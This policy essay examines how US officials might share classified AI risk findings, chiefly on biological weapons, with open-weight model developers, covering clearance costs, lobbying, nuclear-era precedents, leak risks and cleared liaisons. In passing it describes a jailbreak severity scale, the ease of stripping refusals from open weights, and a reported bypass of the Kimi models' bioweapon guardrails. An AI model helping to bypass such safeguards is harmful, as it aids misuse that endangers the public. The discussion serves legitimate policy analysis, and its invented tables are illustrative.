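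Secure rooms are the largest obvious expense. The most sensitive intelligence must stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping and intrusion. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, puts basic security at $50 or more per square foot and a high-end facility at $1,000 or more, on top of normal construction. It also says that small contractors need a SCIF to win certain classified work but cannot justify building one until they have that work. Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation* reported that Moshe Schwartz of the National Defense Industrial Association told a House subcommittee that small businesses should be able to use spare space in existing facilities. The GAO findings above do not include a price for such rooms, so the trade figures are only a rough guide.

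The next table shows how a fixed cost affects two imaginary developers. The costs per square foot come from ClearanceJobs. The other numbers are invented: a room of 500 square feet, staff who cost $200,000 a year each, and annual budgets of $10 million and $10 billion.

| Arrangement | First-year cost | Share of $10 million budget | Share of $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end secure room and two security staff | $900,000 | 9% | 0.009% |
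| Room with basic security and two security staff | $425,000 | 4.25% | 0.00425% |
| No secure room; one employee spends a quarter of her time on clearance matters and reads findings in a government office | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

In every row, the cost is a thousand times greater for the small developer relative to its resources. The cost in the first row might use up its whole safety team's budget, but it can afford the cost in the last. The cheapest arrangement is realistic if officials are willing to provide a place to read the classified findings. Many American start-ups would then find it harder to get a sponsor and wait for the clearance than to pay for it.

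The fixed cost favours large companies over small ones, whether or not they publish their weights. Meta and Nvidia could easily afford the most expensive arrangement in the table, while a small company with a closed model would face the same difficulty as Reflection AI. Secrecy harms open-weight developers more than closed ones only to the extent that they are more often small, academic or foreign.

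### Who influences the rules

A company that helps officials decide which models are dangerous could steer those officials towards a threshold that suits its products. There is good evidence that companies have had access to officials. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the June order, and that its contacts included the Commerce Department, the Treasury and national security agencies. OpenAI published its own proposals on the day President Trump signed the order.

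Anthropic and its partners are drafting a jailbreak severity scale that could affect rivals it does not mention. In the current proposal, a jailbreak is more severe if it adds more to what existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to turn into a real attack and is easier to find. An open-weight model would tend to score badly on effort and ease of discovery, however careful its developer had been, because its refusals are easy to remove. It might do better on the comparison with existing tools once similar models were public. Anthropic proposed the scale for hacking, and no public document shows that officials plan to use it for open weights or biology.

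Access did not give the closed laboratories control over the outcome in the summer of 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American start-ups, sent a letter urging the administration not to ban them. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports its argument that cutting off these models would stifle competition, entrench incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence. The letter also cites a survey of founders connected to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, in which almost half of the companies that responded ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Nobody has independently checked that figure.

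Suhail Doshi, a member of the association, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban that would leave start-ups with fewer cheap models to build on, and added, "It's great for Anthropic." The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026) quotes him and describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. His complaint is good evidence that start-ups fear the large laboratories' influence, but it does not concern secret test results.

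Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter in support of open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also says protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because companies that run open models themselves need chips.

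Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3. They include SpaceX, which owns xAI, so four of the five companies with CAISI agreements, or their parent companies, publicly supported open weights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders share an interest in suppressing open models. However, signing a general letter commits a company to little, and the letter included no request for the government to share test results.

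MacCarthy attributes the August exemption for open-weight models partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The Straits Times reported that the exemption was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The companies with the most contact with officials influenced the rules but did not get everything they wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the one for American stockbrokers, that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews and could strengthen these companies' influence.

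Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition. In a statement that Anthropic published in late July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones were a public good. He supports compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt. He argues that whether open weights increase the risk should emerge from the tests "rather than be decided in advance". He also worries that an attacker with a capable model could turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years.

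OpenAI also wants mandatory testing, but only for the most capable models. CAISI would evaluate them before release and could recommend changes but not block a launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI says the system should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* says OpenAI's proposal reflects business interests as well as safety concerns, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market.

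One detail of OpenAI's proposal gives some support to The Decoder's criticism. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system unless it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would cover the system together with its safeguards. A closed laboratory can submit one finished system for testing, but an open-weight model may run on hundreds of companies' servers with different safeguards. It is unclear which version an evaluator would judge or who would pay for the evaluation.

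Mandatory testing could nevertheless reduce the disadvantage of secrecy. A capable open-weight developer would have to submit its model, which would give it a working relationship with government testers that it lacks under the present exemption. OpenAI also wants developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded. But it wants CAISI to use classified computing as well, and neither OpenAI nor Amodei explains how a company without cleared staff would receive a classified result. Testing does not help a developer much if officials cannot tell it what they found.

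Leading laboratories are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The public would get more American open models, which could ease the start-ups' dependence on the largest companies.

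This would help companies that build on open-weight models more than companies that compete to develop them. Reflection AI might even be worse off, because it would have to compete with free models from laboratories that were also sharing safety information with one another. The bargain would also lead more large companies to make both closed and open models, as OpenAI does. Independent open-weight developers still would not hear about a classified biological finding.

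### Rules based on evidence that developers cannot see

No American rule restricts publishing open weights on the basis of a classified biological finding. The Next Web reports that in July a White House official dismissed reports of a ban on Chinese models as "baseless speculation". The last step of the incumbent-advantage argument is therefore a prediction, and its strength depends on what the government could do and how a developer could respond.

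The Little Tech Association has proposed that American developers be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Secrecy makes this standard hard to apply. Officials could sincerely believe that a classified test had met the standard, but the developer could not check whether the test used its model properly, or whether an older public model would have done just as well.

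Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it could argue this only once it knew what the Amazon researchers had done. If the evidence had been a classified biological test, Anthropic might have been able to show it only to a few cleared employees, and a small open-weight developer would probably have had no one cleared to see it.

The courts offer developers limited help in obtaining classified findings. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply, but did not require officials to disclose classified evidence. An open-weight developer in a similar dispute might win the right to see the government's general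 reasoning but still not learn what its model had done in the test.

An unfair rule is therefore a real risk, but so far the government has come closest to imposing one on a closed laboratory. While the exemption lasts, it is also mainly closed laboratories that face the threat of export controls if they refuse a review. If the administration ended the exemption after a classified biological finding, open-weight developers would face the same pressure with less money and fewer contacts.

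### How the Atomic Energy Commission handled similar secrets

Civilian nuclear power is a precedent for the US government holding secrets that private companies want. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) controlled American nuclear technology from 1947 until the mid-1970s. It promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, and ran its own research programme through government laboratories and contractors.

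In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission let a few industrial teams study secret reactor data, which gave their members a head start. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In 1955 the commission began to issue access permits much more widely. A company could see the less sensitive data without a government contract, as long as it showed that it might use them in its business. Employees who would see only these data could get clearance faster. Hundreds of companies obtained permits.

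The permits show that a government can open classified information to commercial firms on easier terms than an open-weight developer would face today. But they did not put the firms on an equal footing. General Electric and Westinghouse came to dominate the reactor business, partly because they had built naval reactors for the government and their engineers had experience that newcomers could not get from reports. An AI company that has worked beside government testers for two years may have a similar lead over one that only reads their conclusions. The commission also declassified much reactor research around the time of an international conference in Geneva in 1955, which helped companies that had never held a permit.

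The commission was stricter about gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb. In the 1960s some companies were researching centrifuges with their own money, under the commission's security rules. The commission stopped this private work in 1967 because it feared the technology would spread to other countries. It continued its own centrifuge programme and did not let selected companies back into enrichment research until the early 1970s.

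The halt gave the commission's contractors an advantage as a side effect, but the security concern was sound. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. A biological finding could similarly benefit companies already inside the classified programme if officials had strong reasons to keep it secret.

The commission's motives are harder to judge in its dispute with KMS Fusion. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had advised the commission, worked with KMS Industries, a Michigan company, to develop a way to produce fusion in tiny fuel pellets with lasers. When the company sought patents around 1969, the commission treated the ideas as secret and tried to stop the work. It suspected that Brueckner had drawn on classified research he had seen as an adviser. But the commission's laboratories were also working on laser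 fusion, so it was restricting a competitor.

In 1971 the two sides agreed that KMS could continue at its own expense under the commission's security rules. Three years later KMS reported that it had produced fusion with a laser, apparently before any of the government's laboratories. The secrecy had delayed a capable rival but not shut it out. But KMS had a prominent physicist and enough money to keep negotiating, and a smaller company might have given up.

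The commission could restrict information that KMS produced itself, because the Atomic Energy Act covers certain nuclear information no matter who produces it. Officials do not have this power over AI developers, since the ordinary classification rules do not normally reach a private company's own biological research. An open-weight developer that discovers a danger independently can therefore correct its model and warn others. CAISI also sells no models, so it has no product of its own to protect.

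In another respect, the current arrangements carry a greater risk of favouritism than the centrifuge halt or the KMS dispute did. Those cases mainly benefited the government's own programmes, while the companies that work with CAISI compete directly with the developers left out. If officials brief OpenAI on a biological danger but not Reflection AI, a private company gains from the secrecy, even if nobody intended it to. Officials could reduce that risk by borrowing a principle from the access permits and treating a developer's plan to publish a capable model as sufficient reason to brief it.

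## The case for not telling open-weight developers

Briefing every developer that plans to publish a capable model would reveal the finding to more people, and some of them might pass it on. Someone could accept that secrecy gives closed laboratories an unfair lead and still prefer it to that risk. No US official is known to have made this case in public for biological findings. The case rests on four claims: a developer's fix can reveal what the government found, open projects and foreign companies cannot keep a secret from rival governments, a warning comes too late once the weights are published, and officials cannot check whether a developer acted on a warning.

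Even a small chance of a leak matters because the possible harm is so large. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. If COVID-19 killed 30 million people, an added 0.1 percent chance per year of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and the essay puts the added chance somewhat higher. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many competent people would attempt an attack. It also supports telling developers, since a warning might keep such a model off the internet.

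### A fix can reveal the finding

A developer that filters a subject out of its training data creates a record of what it removed. In the data filtering experiment described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, their training data, and models trained with and without the filter, so that other researchers could study the effects. If the subject had been classified, these releases would have revealed it. A reader could read the filter's list of terms, compare the filtered data with the original, or ask both models the same questions and see where their answers differ.

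A developer that publishes only weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can keep its filter and data private. Outsiders can still compare the new model with the old one, but the two differ in many ways, and outsiders would notice that a subject had been filtered out only if they asked the models about it. Ai2 also publishes its data and code, so it could hardly filter out a secret subject without disclosing it.

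A developer can disguise a fix. Suppose it publishes a list of 1,000 filtered terms and adds five more after a briefing. Anyone who compares the two lists will find the five. If the developer adds 200 harmless terms in the same update, only 5 of the 205 new entries come from the finding. An expert could probably rule out many of the decoys, and the model would lose some harmless knowledge. An open project could instead withhold one component. O'Brien and colleagues drew their terms from a dataset whose owners release it only to people who apply for access.

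Some biosecurity researchers have already decided that publishing a general list of what to withhold does more good than harm. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full a scheme that sorts biological data into five levels by how much each type might contribute to dangerous capabilities, and proposes stricter controls for each level. But its categories are broad and come from open science, so it is a weaker precedent for publishing one narrow subject that only the government knows to be dangerous.

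An attacker could also use a list of what a model lacks to decide what to put back through further training, as has been done with Evo 2. Bloomfield and colleagues want the most hazardous new data to be controlled before AI developers can obtain them, and argue that this would make open release less worrying. An attacker who knew what was missing would still have to get hold of it. The proposal would not help with data that are already public.

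Closed laboratories can also reveal a finding through their fixes. Customers can notice if a hosted model suddenly refuses questions about an apparently harmless subject. The laboratory can block accounts that seem to be probing for the limits, but it cannot hide the refusals. An open-weight developer, meanwhile, can respond by withholding the weights, which reveals almost nothing about the subject. The first claim is therefore a good reason not to give a detailed finding to a project that publishes everything, but a weak reason to withhold a bare warning from a company that publishes only weights.

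### Contributors abroad and rival governments

Some open projects have volunteers in many countries who discuss changes in public. A maintainer who insisted on deleting certain documents would have to ask the others to trust her or explain why, and briefing all the contributors would amount to publishing the findings.

But an American company can train a model privately, with a small staff, and publish only the weights. Keeping a secret there is no harder than at a closed laboratory of the same size. The worry about contributors therefore applies to volunteer projects and some academic groups, but hardly at all to a company like Nvidia.

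The worry about rival governments is more serious because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials would have to assume that anything they told Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai could reach Beijing.

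Proposed export rules could tie Chinese open-weight developers more closely to the state. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft rules would cover core technologies of very large models and of models that rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Consultation on the draft ran until November 15, 2026. If the final rules require approval before a company publishes such a model's weights, Chinese officials would probably learn more about the model's abilities, but they would also gain a way to stop a dangerous release.

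How much Beijing could gain from a finding depends on how detailed it is. A statement that a Chinese model is dangerous in biology would add little to what Chinese scientists could learn by testing the model themselves. The test questions could reveal much more, because they might show what American scientists know about weapons. China would also suffer from a pandemic caused by misuse of a Chinese model, so it has its own reason to act on a warning.

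Excluding Chinese developers also means not warning the companies whose models people download most. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recognised a similar problem with restricting American weights. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models did not restrict them too.

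Closed laboratories also employ foreign nationals, as Anthropic does, and they also lose secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* describes most AI companies as "very leaky", although this refers to training methods rather than findings about weapons. Clearances reduce the danger by limiting who hears a finding, and they would do the same at an American open-weight company with cleared staff.

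### Weights that are already public

A developer that is warned about a model it has already published cannot recall the copies, and by then there may be a great many. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and that about 40 percent of new derivative models on the hosting site Hugging Face build on them. In June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model based on Qwen, according to Lawfare. If Qwen turned out to have a dangerous capability, Alibaba could not remove it from the downloaded copies or the models built on them.

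A leaked warning could also reveal to attackers which model to download. This would help them less if the finding concerns the model at the top of the public rankings, because they would probably have started there anyway. But if it concerns a mediocre model with one unexpected ability, the model's name alone would give them most of the important information in the finding.

Governments have already accepted this risk for hacking, since NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 a few days before the weights were due. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere. Anyone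 planning an intrusion could learn that a better downloadable tool was coming. But companies could also use those days to fix their software, whereas the public can do much less with a warning about biology.

Public discussion might also draw attention to AI as a route to bioterrorism. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* acknowledges that it carries this risk itself and concludes that the discussion is worthwhile, though "this doesn't seem totally obvious".

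A coarse warning can reduce these risks. Wallace and colleagues published a conclusion of this kind about OpenAI's gpt-oss. The GAO went further in November 2026 and published a dangerous finding about chatbots. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the GAO withheld its prompts and did not tie the results to named products. Neither case shows that a coarse warning can be both safe and useful. OpenAI's result was reassuring, so it gave attackers no reason to seek out gpt-oss, and developers could not tell from the GAO's anonymous results whether their own models had the problem. A private warning to one developer would have to name the model, but it could leave out nearly everything else.

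The main reply to the third claim is that a developer can still change its next model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that filtering out the relevant data, or robustly removing the capability after training, might cut the risk from an open-weight model by half or two-thirds. This figure is a guess, but a developer that doesn't know its current model is dangerous could miss the chance to make such a reduction. It will probably train its next model on much the same data, and that model will probably be more capable.

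### Checking that the developer acted

Officials take a risk whenever they share a finding, and they would want to confirm that the developer used it. Confirming this is fairly easy when a closed laboratory cooperates. OpenAI sent SecureBio the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days before the launch, which left time to test the correction.

An open-weight developer without an agreement may offer only its word. After Mindgard, a testing firm, reported a weakness in the biology-related safeguards of two Kimi models, Moonshot said it was reviewing the issue internally and talking to Mindgard, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot may have been sincere, but outsiders cannot check an internal review.

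OpenAI's correction was easy to check because the company was willing to share unreleased versions, and an open-weight developer could do the same. Officials could brief a developer on the condition that it submit its next model for testing before publishing the weights. A developer that broke the agreement would lose future briefings. The government has little more power over closed laboratories, since no law requires them to act on CAISI's findings either.

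Open weights make some checks easier, because the version that government scientists download and test cannot change afterwards, whereas a closed laboratory could loosen its filters the day after a test. The companies that signed July's letter in support of open weights argued more broadly that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", CBS News reported. Open models do help people discover vulnerabilities, but a fix reaches only those who switch to the corrected version, and an attacker would keep the old one. Testing before release is therefore far more useful than testing afterwards, but officials cannot count on being able to do it without the developer's consent.

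### An invented case

Suppose an American company published the weights of a model six months ago. Government scientists download it, remove its refusals and find that it helps novices get past a difficult stage of weapons work. They classify the finding. The company will soon choose the training data for its next model. Officials can tell the company, tell the firms that host the model, or tell no one.

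A developer that is told of a classified finding can filter the training data for its next model and add filters to its own online service. It could also take down the current model's download page, but an unexplained removal would attract attention to the model. Retiring the model when its successor comes out might be better because it would look routine, but until then the developer would knowingly be leaving a dangerous model available.

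Some hosts run the model for customers and could quietly add filters, though these would not affect anyone who had downloaded the weights. Others, like Hugging Face, distribute the files and could delete them, but experience with models for making sexual deepfakes suggests that deletion would be incomplete. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of specific models, it removed only some of them. Many of these models had come from another site, Civitai. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to copy the models to Hugging Face after Civitai announced a ban. A large language model is a much bigger file, which would discourage casual copying, but many companies and universities would already have their own copies.

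Hosts would also have to protect what officials told them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a breach of its systems in July, after which the company advised users to replace their access tokens. Nothing suggests the intruders were looking for biological secrets, but the incident shows a host can be a target.

Officials could tell no one in the AI industry and still act to reduce the risk. Steph Guerra of RAND describes a defence with several layers, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for early signs of misuse, and responding quickly to an attack and tracing who was behind it. Officials could strengthen these layers without naming the model. If they could reliably stop an attacker from getting materials, it would matter less that the company didn't know about the problem, though the company would still publish its next model with the same problem.

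A rough calculation shows how the options compare. All the numbers are invented:

- The next model would cause 20 expected deaths if nothing changed. There is a 50 percent chance that a warned company filters its data, which would halve the harm, so the warning avoids 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 expected deaths.
- Ten hosts acting together would avoid 1 expected death from the current model.
- Each organisation has a 3 percent chance of leaking what it hears, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.97ⁿ.
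- A leak that only identifies the model as dangerous adds 5 expected deaths. A leak of the detailed finding adds 100.

| Who hears | Chance of a leak | Deaths avoided before leaks | Net, if officials only name the model | Net, if they share the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 3% | 5 | 4.85 | 2 |
| Ten hosts | 26% | 1 | −0.3 | −25 |
| The company and ten hosts | 28% | 6 | 4.6 | −22 |
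| No one | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, telling the company is better than silence, even if it is told the details, because few people have to know. Telling the hosts does more harm than good. The table also understates that harm, because if ten sites deleted the same model in one week, everyone would see which model the finding concerned, even without a leak.

Sharing the details with the company stops being worthwhile once the chance of a leak exceeds 5 percent. If five people in a volunteer project had to know, and each were as likely to leak as a company in the table, the chance of a leak would be about 14 percent. A warning that named only the model would still be worth giving to that project, because it would reduce expected deaths by about 4.3 on balance.

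If a company would ignore a warning, giving one has no benefit and still risks a leak, so silence is better even if officials would reveal very little. A late warning can be almost as useless. If the company has already trained its next model and won't delay the release, the warning can influence only the model after that, and by then two dangerous sets of weights will be public and impossible to recall.

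## Cleared liaisons

Officials who want to warn a developer but fear a leak can limit who hears the finding by sharing it only with a cleared liaison, who could serve one developer or several. The liaison would hold a security clearance, receive classified findings on the developer's behalf, and advise colleagues who have no clearances. This protects the finding well, but the people who build the model would have to act on advice that nobody is allowed to explain to them.

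### From sponsor to advice

Suppose an American start-up without a facility clearance wants a biologist on its safety team to become its cleared liaison. A government agency would have to sponsor her. Under a 2010 executive order, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already sponsors people at private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. They can hold personal clearances even if their employers are not approved to keep classified material. DHS recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including information technology, but it is unclear whether a company that publishes model weights would qualify. The Energy Department might be a more natural sponsor, because its national laboratories employ biologists and have secure rooms.

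Getting the clearance would take months. The liaison would then tell officials which subjects her company already covers and when its next training run starts, so they could decide which findings she needs to know.

Officials would then read her in, which means briefing her on one classified matter after she agrees in writing to protect it. With full detail rather than only a threshold result, she could better judge whether the finding applies to her company's model, but she would also have more to conceal. The briefing would take place in a government office or a national laboratory, and she would leave without documents or notes.

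A cleared liaison's job is hardest when she goes back to work and may use only approved wording with engineers who have no clearances. A harmless-sounding remark in her own words could reveal the finding. If she suggests another virology test, her colleagues will suspect that the problem is in virology. She might have to stop working on the data filter, since anyone could read her additions to it.

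Officials could reduce the risk of a slip by approving a few sentences in advance. The ones in this table are invented.

| Approved advice | What an engineer could infer |
|---|---|
| "I have no objection to this release." | Very little, if she gives this answer for most releases |
| "Delay publication by 60 days." | Officials have some concern about the model |
| "Repeat your misuse tests, assuming an attacker with more money." | The model may have an ability that the tests missed |
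| "Filter this subject out of the next training run." | The subject of the finding |

The liaison would need to give one of these answers before every release. If she spoke only when something was wrong, her colleagues would learn to draw conclusions from her silence, and they could infer a good deal from an unusual pause after she visited a government office.

### Why anyone would believe the advice

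An engineer who is told "do not release" without a reason can think of several explanations besides danger. Officials may be overcautious, or may not know that an older public model can do the same thing. The liaison may have misunderstood a test outside her specialty. If the company's main rival also works with the government, some people will suspect the rival of influencing the instruction.

British courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Since 1997, lawyers with security clearances, called special advocates, have represented people in some immigration and terrorism cases that depend on secret evidence. Once an advocate has seen the evidence, she generally cannot discuss the case with the person she represents without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, had to learn enough about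 the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The judges did not think a trustworthy intermediary was enough. A developer has less at stake than someone who may lose his liberty, but it has the same difficulty responding to findings it cannot see.

How much a company should trust a liaison's warning depends heavily on how often she warns about harmless models. Suppose 2 of every 100 models she considers are dangerous enough to withhold. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

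| Dangerous models she warns about | Harmless models she warns about | Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | Chance that it is dangerous after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 89% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 80% | 1.2% |

Even if a liaison warned about only one harmless model in 20, three-quarters of her warnings would be false, because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones. The liaison in the last row misses more than half of the dangerous models, so her approval is less reassuring, but her warnings are far more credible.

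She could therefore ask for less when the evidence is weaker. A 25 percent chance of serious danger is a good reason to delay publication for two months and run more tests, but many companies would not abandon a model because of it.

Companies would also want to know how often a liaison's warnings had been right. This is difficult to establish because outsiders don't find out whether a model was dangerous if its developer withholds it after a warning. Officials could have reviewers with clearances re-examine old warnings and publish how many were justified, without naming the models. They could also test the people who write the warnings by having them assess models whose dangers are already known.

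A second liaison who reads the same classified report would help less than it might seem, because both liaisons will tend to make the same mistake if the report is wrong. She would add more if she could examine the test itself, or ask government scientists to repeat it on an older public model.

The company can also depend less on whether its engineers believe the liaison by deciding beforehand what effect her advice will have. It might let her delay any publication by 60 days without giving a reason, and allow its chief executive to overrule her only in writing. Engineers who joined under that rule might resent a delay, but nobody would have to persuade them each time.

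Officials could instead brief the person who makes the decision. Federal News Network reported that in 2024 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, was developing guidance on one-time read-ins for people outside government. Such a read-in covers a single matter, so a founder who is a US citizen might hear the reason for a warning without becoming a permanent liaison. She would still have to give her staff an order without explaining it, though she would herself lose a great deal by giving it.

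A company might prefer not to have a liaison. Once the liaison has passed on a warning, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know of any danger, and someone harmed by its model could use the warning against it in court. Protection from lawsuits would make companies more willing to listen. But if the protection also covered companies that published a model despite a warning, they would have less reason to act on warnings.

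### A liaison inside the company

A liaison on the company's staff knows the model and hears about the next training run early enough to ask officials about it. Her colleagues know her, and if she owns shares in the company, they have more reason to believe a warning that costs her money. But those shares may also make officials doubt that she would give one. A small company would also depend on one person, and if she left, it might take most of a year to replace her.

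The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, comes closest to authorizing such arrangements. It directed the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, a period that ended on October 3. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and help with vetting personnel. Agencies do not have to publish a list of partners.

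The partnerships' purpose fits open-weight developers badly. Officials are to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from malicious distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. An open-weight developer needs protection from theft only until it publishes its model's weights. The memorandum does not mention biological risk. The president told agencies to use open-source AI and suppliers "large and small" as sources of technology for the government, but did not promise to brief these developers and suppliers on dangers.

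Agencies could still read the provision generously. It does not bar companies that publish weights, and the list of things a partnership "may include" is not exhaustive. An American start-up with a strong model could reasonably ask to join. A university would have a weaker claim, since it is not a company.

Before the memorandum, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had argued for sharing intelligence with AI companies. Its argument mostly concerned China's theft of model weights, but it also recommended that CAISI and the national laboratories continue to use classified datasets to test models for chemical and biological risks, citing the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET accepts that some intelligence will be too sensitive to share because it could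 expose sources or methods. It does not say who at a company should receive the rest, or what that person may tell the engineers.

### A liaison shared by small developers

Ten small developers could share a liaison who works for a non-profit or a national laboratory. If each published three models a year, she would advise on 30 releases instead of three, so her record would build up ten times as fast. She could also be a better biologist than any of the ten could afford to hire. But each developer would have to show its unreleased work to someone who also advises its rivals, and she would know each model less well. Developers could also compare the advice they received. If she advised four of them in the same week to filter the same subject, they could easily guess that the advice came from a single finding.

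An industry body could host a cleared liaison. CSET suggested that the Frontier Model Forum act as a point of contact between its members and national security agencies, which would save each company from building its own channel. The Forum had six members at the time, all leading AI companies. One of them, Meta, had published many open-weight models, so releasing open weights did not rule out membership, but a small developer outside the Forum would gain nothing from the arrangement.

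The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something closer to a shared liaison. It wants the Defense Department to name certain federally funded research centres, which private organisations run for the government, as outside assessors for the classified cyber benchmarking process. Its candidates include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure rooms and cleared employees, and they sell no AI models. A biological version could give small developers a trusted reader of classified findings without requiring a new institution.

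The Federation also points out that officials have no established criteria for who counts as a "trusted partner" under the June order, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. An open-weight developer could then at least find out whether it qualified.

Shared liaisons could also come from a reserve of outside experts. *After Mythos*, a playbook for the government by Rosen and Covino, proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have clearances. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, published the playbook after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The government would call up the experts as special government employees, who are temporary advisers serving no more than 130 days in a year. An emergency council could also convene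 them after a serious AI incident. President Trump ordered something similar in NSPM-11, which directs officials to start work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government.

Neither text restricts the reserve to employees of frontier companies (those with the most advanced models). A researcher from Ai2 or a university could join, so the reserve is the part of these plans most accessible to open-weight developers. But its members would advise the government, and someone who learned of a biological finding during her service could not use it at her regular job without permission. Ethics law would also normally keep her from working on government matters that affect her employer's finances, which could well include a decision about the employer's next model.

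A reserve could still help if the government lent its members to AI developers. A professor with no stake in any AI company could read the findings as a temporary official and then give approved advice to several developers. Neither Rosen and Covino nor the White House proposes this.

### A standing centre

Besides passing on advice, a permanent centre could employ its own scientists, run classified tests on its own computers, and keep working when one liaison leaves. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI who once directed the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, has the most detailed plan for one. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she calls it an AI Threat Fusion Center and wants it to start with biological risks. She argues that government and industry already have channels for sharing information about hacking, at least when it is unclassified, but none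 for biology.

Officials and companies would govern the centre together. The government would share threat intelligence that helps companies design safeguards, and companies would report suspicious behaviour and dangerous abilities in their models. The centre would not pass company information to regulators or the police for use against the company that supplied it. Hersman models the centre's handling of information about Americans on that of the National Counterterrorism Center.

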